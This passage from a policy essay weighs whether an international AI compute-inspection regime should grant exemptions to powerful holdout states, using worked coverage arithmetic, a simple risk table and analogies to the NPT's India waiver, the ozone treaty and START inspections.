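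The distinction between civilian and military sites may also be the wrong basis for deciding which to inspect. Commercial laboratories develop many of the most capable systems, and a loss of control could begin in one of them. If a state could close any site to inspectors by calling it military, it could move its most advanced training to such a site, and inspectors at the open sites would have little warning of what that training might produce.

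### A worked example

Suppose a holdout state has 30 percent of the computing capacity that matters for dangerous AI. Every other state has joined the regime and accepts full inspection, so inspectors cover 70 percent. The holdout offers to open half of its capacity to inspection if it can keep the other half closed. Accepting the offer would raise coverage to 85 percent.

Some members might respond by withdrawing part of their own capacity from inspection. If they withdraw *w* percentage points, coverage becomes 85 − *w*, so the exemption increases coverage only if *w* is less than 15, which is about a fifth of the 70 points the members have between them.

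The margin shrinks if the holdout offers less. If it opens only a tenth of its capacity, the gain is 3 points, and the departure of one fairly small member could cancel it. Inspections that would have happened anyway should not count toward the gain. If the holdout's chip suppliers had already insisted on inspecting capacity worth 10 of the 15 points, the exemption itself would add only 5.

Nuclear history suggests that members of an AI regime might react very little to an exemption for a powerful state. No state left the NPT after the India waiver, and there is little evidence that any state refused an Additional Protocol because of it. But members of an AI regime would have more reason to react. Most NPT members did not want a bomb, so India's exemption did them little harm. Members of an AI regime might be holding back a profitable technology while companies in the exempted state went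 ahead with it, and their own companies would lobby for the same freedom.

The inspected share can also rise while closed capacity grows. Suppose the deal lets the holdout import chips, and the holdout uses them to add 15 points of inspected capacity for civilian work. It then puts another 15 points of chips made at home, which civilian work would otherwise have needed, into closed data centres. The world's total is now 130, of which inspectors cover 100, or 77 percent. The inspected share is up from the original 70 percent, but closed capacity is back at 30, its level before the deal. Critics of the India agreement feared that imported uranium would have the same effect.

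### If any uninspected capacity is enough

The example assumes that each increase in coverage makes the world a little safer. That may be true of dangers that grow with the amount of unsupervised computing, such as fraud or routine cyberattacks, but it would be false if a single closed data centre could produce a system that nobody could control.

The deal's value depends on how much computing power a catastrophe requires. If it takes 20 points under one government's control, the deal is excellent, because it cuts the holdout's closed capacity from 30 points to 15. If it takes 10, the deal prevents nothing, since 15 is still enough. If any amount is enough, 85 percent coverage is no better than 70, and the number of states with closed capacity matters more than how much each one has.

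Suppose, for illustration, that each state with any closed capacity has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that two members with 3 points each withdraw entirely in response to the exemption.

| Outcome | Coverage | States with closed capacity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 70% | 1 | 5% |
| Exemption, nobody withdraws | 85% | 1 | 5% |
| Exemption, two small members withdraw | 79% | 3 | About 14% |

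The third outcome still has better coverage than having no exemption, but it carries almost three times the risk. Even if the holdout halved its own chance of causing a catastrophe by opening half of its capacity, the total risk would still be about 12 percent.

Refusing the exemption would not make anyone safe in this case either, because the holdout would still keep all 30 points closed to inspection. The choice would depend on which course is more likely to lead to full inspection later. The Indian case isn't encouraging for those who see partial inspection as a first step, since India opened what it had promised in 2006 but none of its other important plants.

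Nobody knows where the threshold is. It is probably well above zero, because training the most capable models currently takes very large data centres, but better methods could lower it. Inspection might also be worth less than the example assumes. Britain's AI Security Institute has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If so, inspectors could have full access to a system and still not know whether it was safe. A regime would then need the power to stop a project as well as inspect it, and an exempted state would probably resist that even more than inspection.

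### Exempt, refuse or set criteria

Supporters of an exemption can argue that an agreement without the United States or China would leave out the most important developers. Other countries cannot force either one to join. Partial access would let inspectors learn how these developers work, and might bring reports of accidents that would otherwise stay secret. The NPT has lasted more than half a century with privileges for five members and exceptions for three outsiders.

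The state asking for the exemption would choose what to close to inspectors, as India did. A leading AI developer's government would have good reason to close its most advanced projects, and inspectors might then learn very little from the open part. The exemption could also be as hard to revoke as India's waiver if members had to decide by consensus.

The case for refusing exemptions rests mainly on competition. Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races and found that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. If the United States could keep its leading projects closed, China would be very unlikely to open its own, so exempting one would probably mean exempting both. Companies elsewhere would then ask why they should accept limits. Refusing exemptions could also work well against states that need imported chips. The ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members from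 the start, and nearly every country eventually joined.

Refusal is much weaker against a state that needs nothing from the regime. Members could exclude the United States and still not know what its developers were doing. They might have more success by offering it something other than an exemption. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, sometimes at short notice. Each accepted this to see what the other had. The United States and China might accept inspection of their AI projects for the same reason, even if nothing else members could offer would persuade them. Such a deal would depend on relations between the two. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in the last START treaty the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine.

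A regime could also offer exceptions to every state. A state might keep a few data centres closed if it declared all its chips, kept each closed site below a size limit and let outsiders test any model before it left the site. The exception would expire unless the state proved again that it met the terms. Eligibility would depend on a state's conduct, not its name, as it does under the ozone treaty's clause for outsiders that comply with its limits. Members would have less reason to withdraw in protest, because they could use the exception themselves.

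That is also its main drawback. If every state in the example could keep half of its capacity closed, as the holdout wants, coverage would fall to 50 percent, below the 70 percent that inspectors had without the holdout. An exception open to everyone increases coverage only if it lets each state close less than 30 percent. The holdout would therefore have to accept a much smaller exception than it asked for, and it might refuse. If any amount of closed capacity is enough for a catastrophe, no such exception is safe.

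Powerful states could also write the criteria to suit themselves, as the drafters of the NPT did with the 1967 cutoff. A limit on the size of closed sites could be so high that only the United States and China would come near it. An independent body would have to judge whether a state met the criteria, because a state with a veto could otherwise approve its own exception.

Even with these problems, criteria seem the better choice for countries like the UAE, which want chips and have nowhere else to get them in large numbers. Criteria are less likely to work on the United States and China. Giving those two countries extra seats, more time or mutual inspection would weaken the regime less than letting them keep their most advanced projects closed to inspectors. If the regime exists to keep humans in control of AI, closed projects would remove most of its value even if no other member withdrew.

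In one sense, Britain is drafting its standards early enough to set strict terms for any exception, since the compact has no members yet. But everyone can already guess which two countries would want the largest exceptions, and Burnham needs both to sign.
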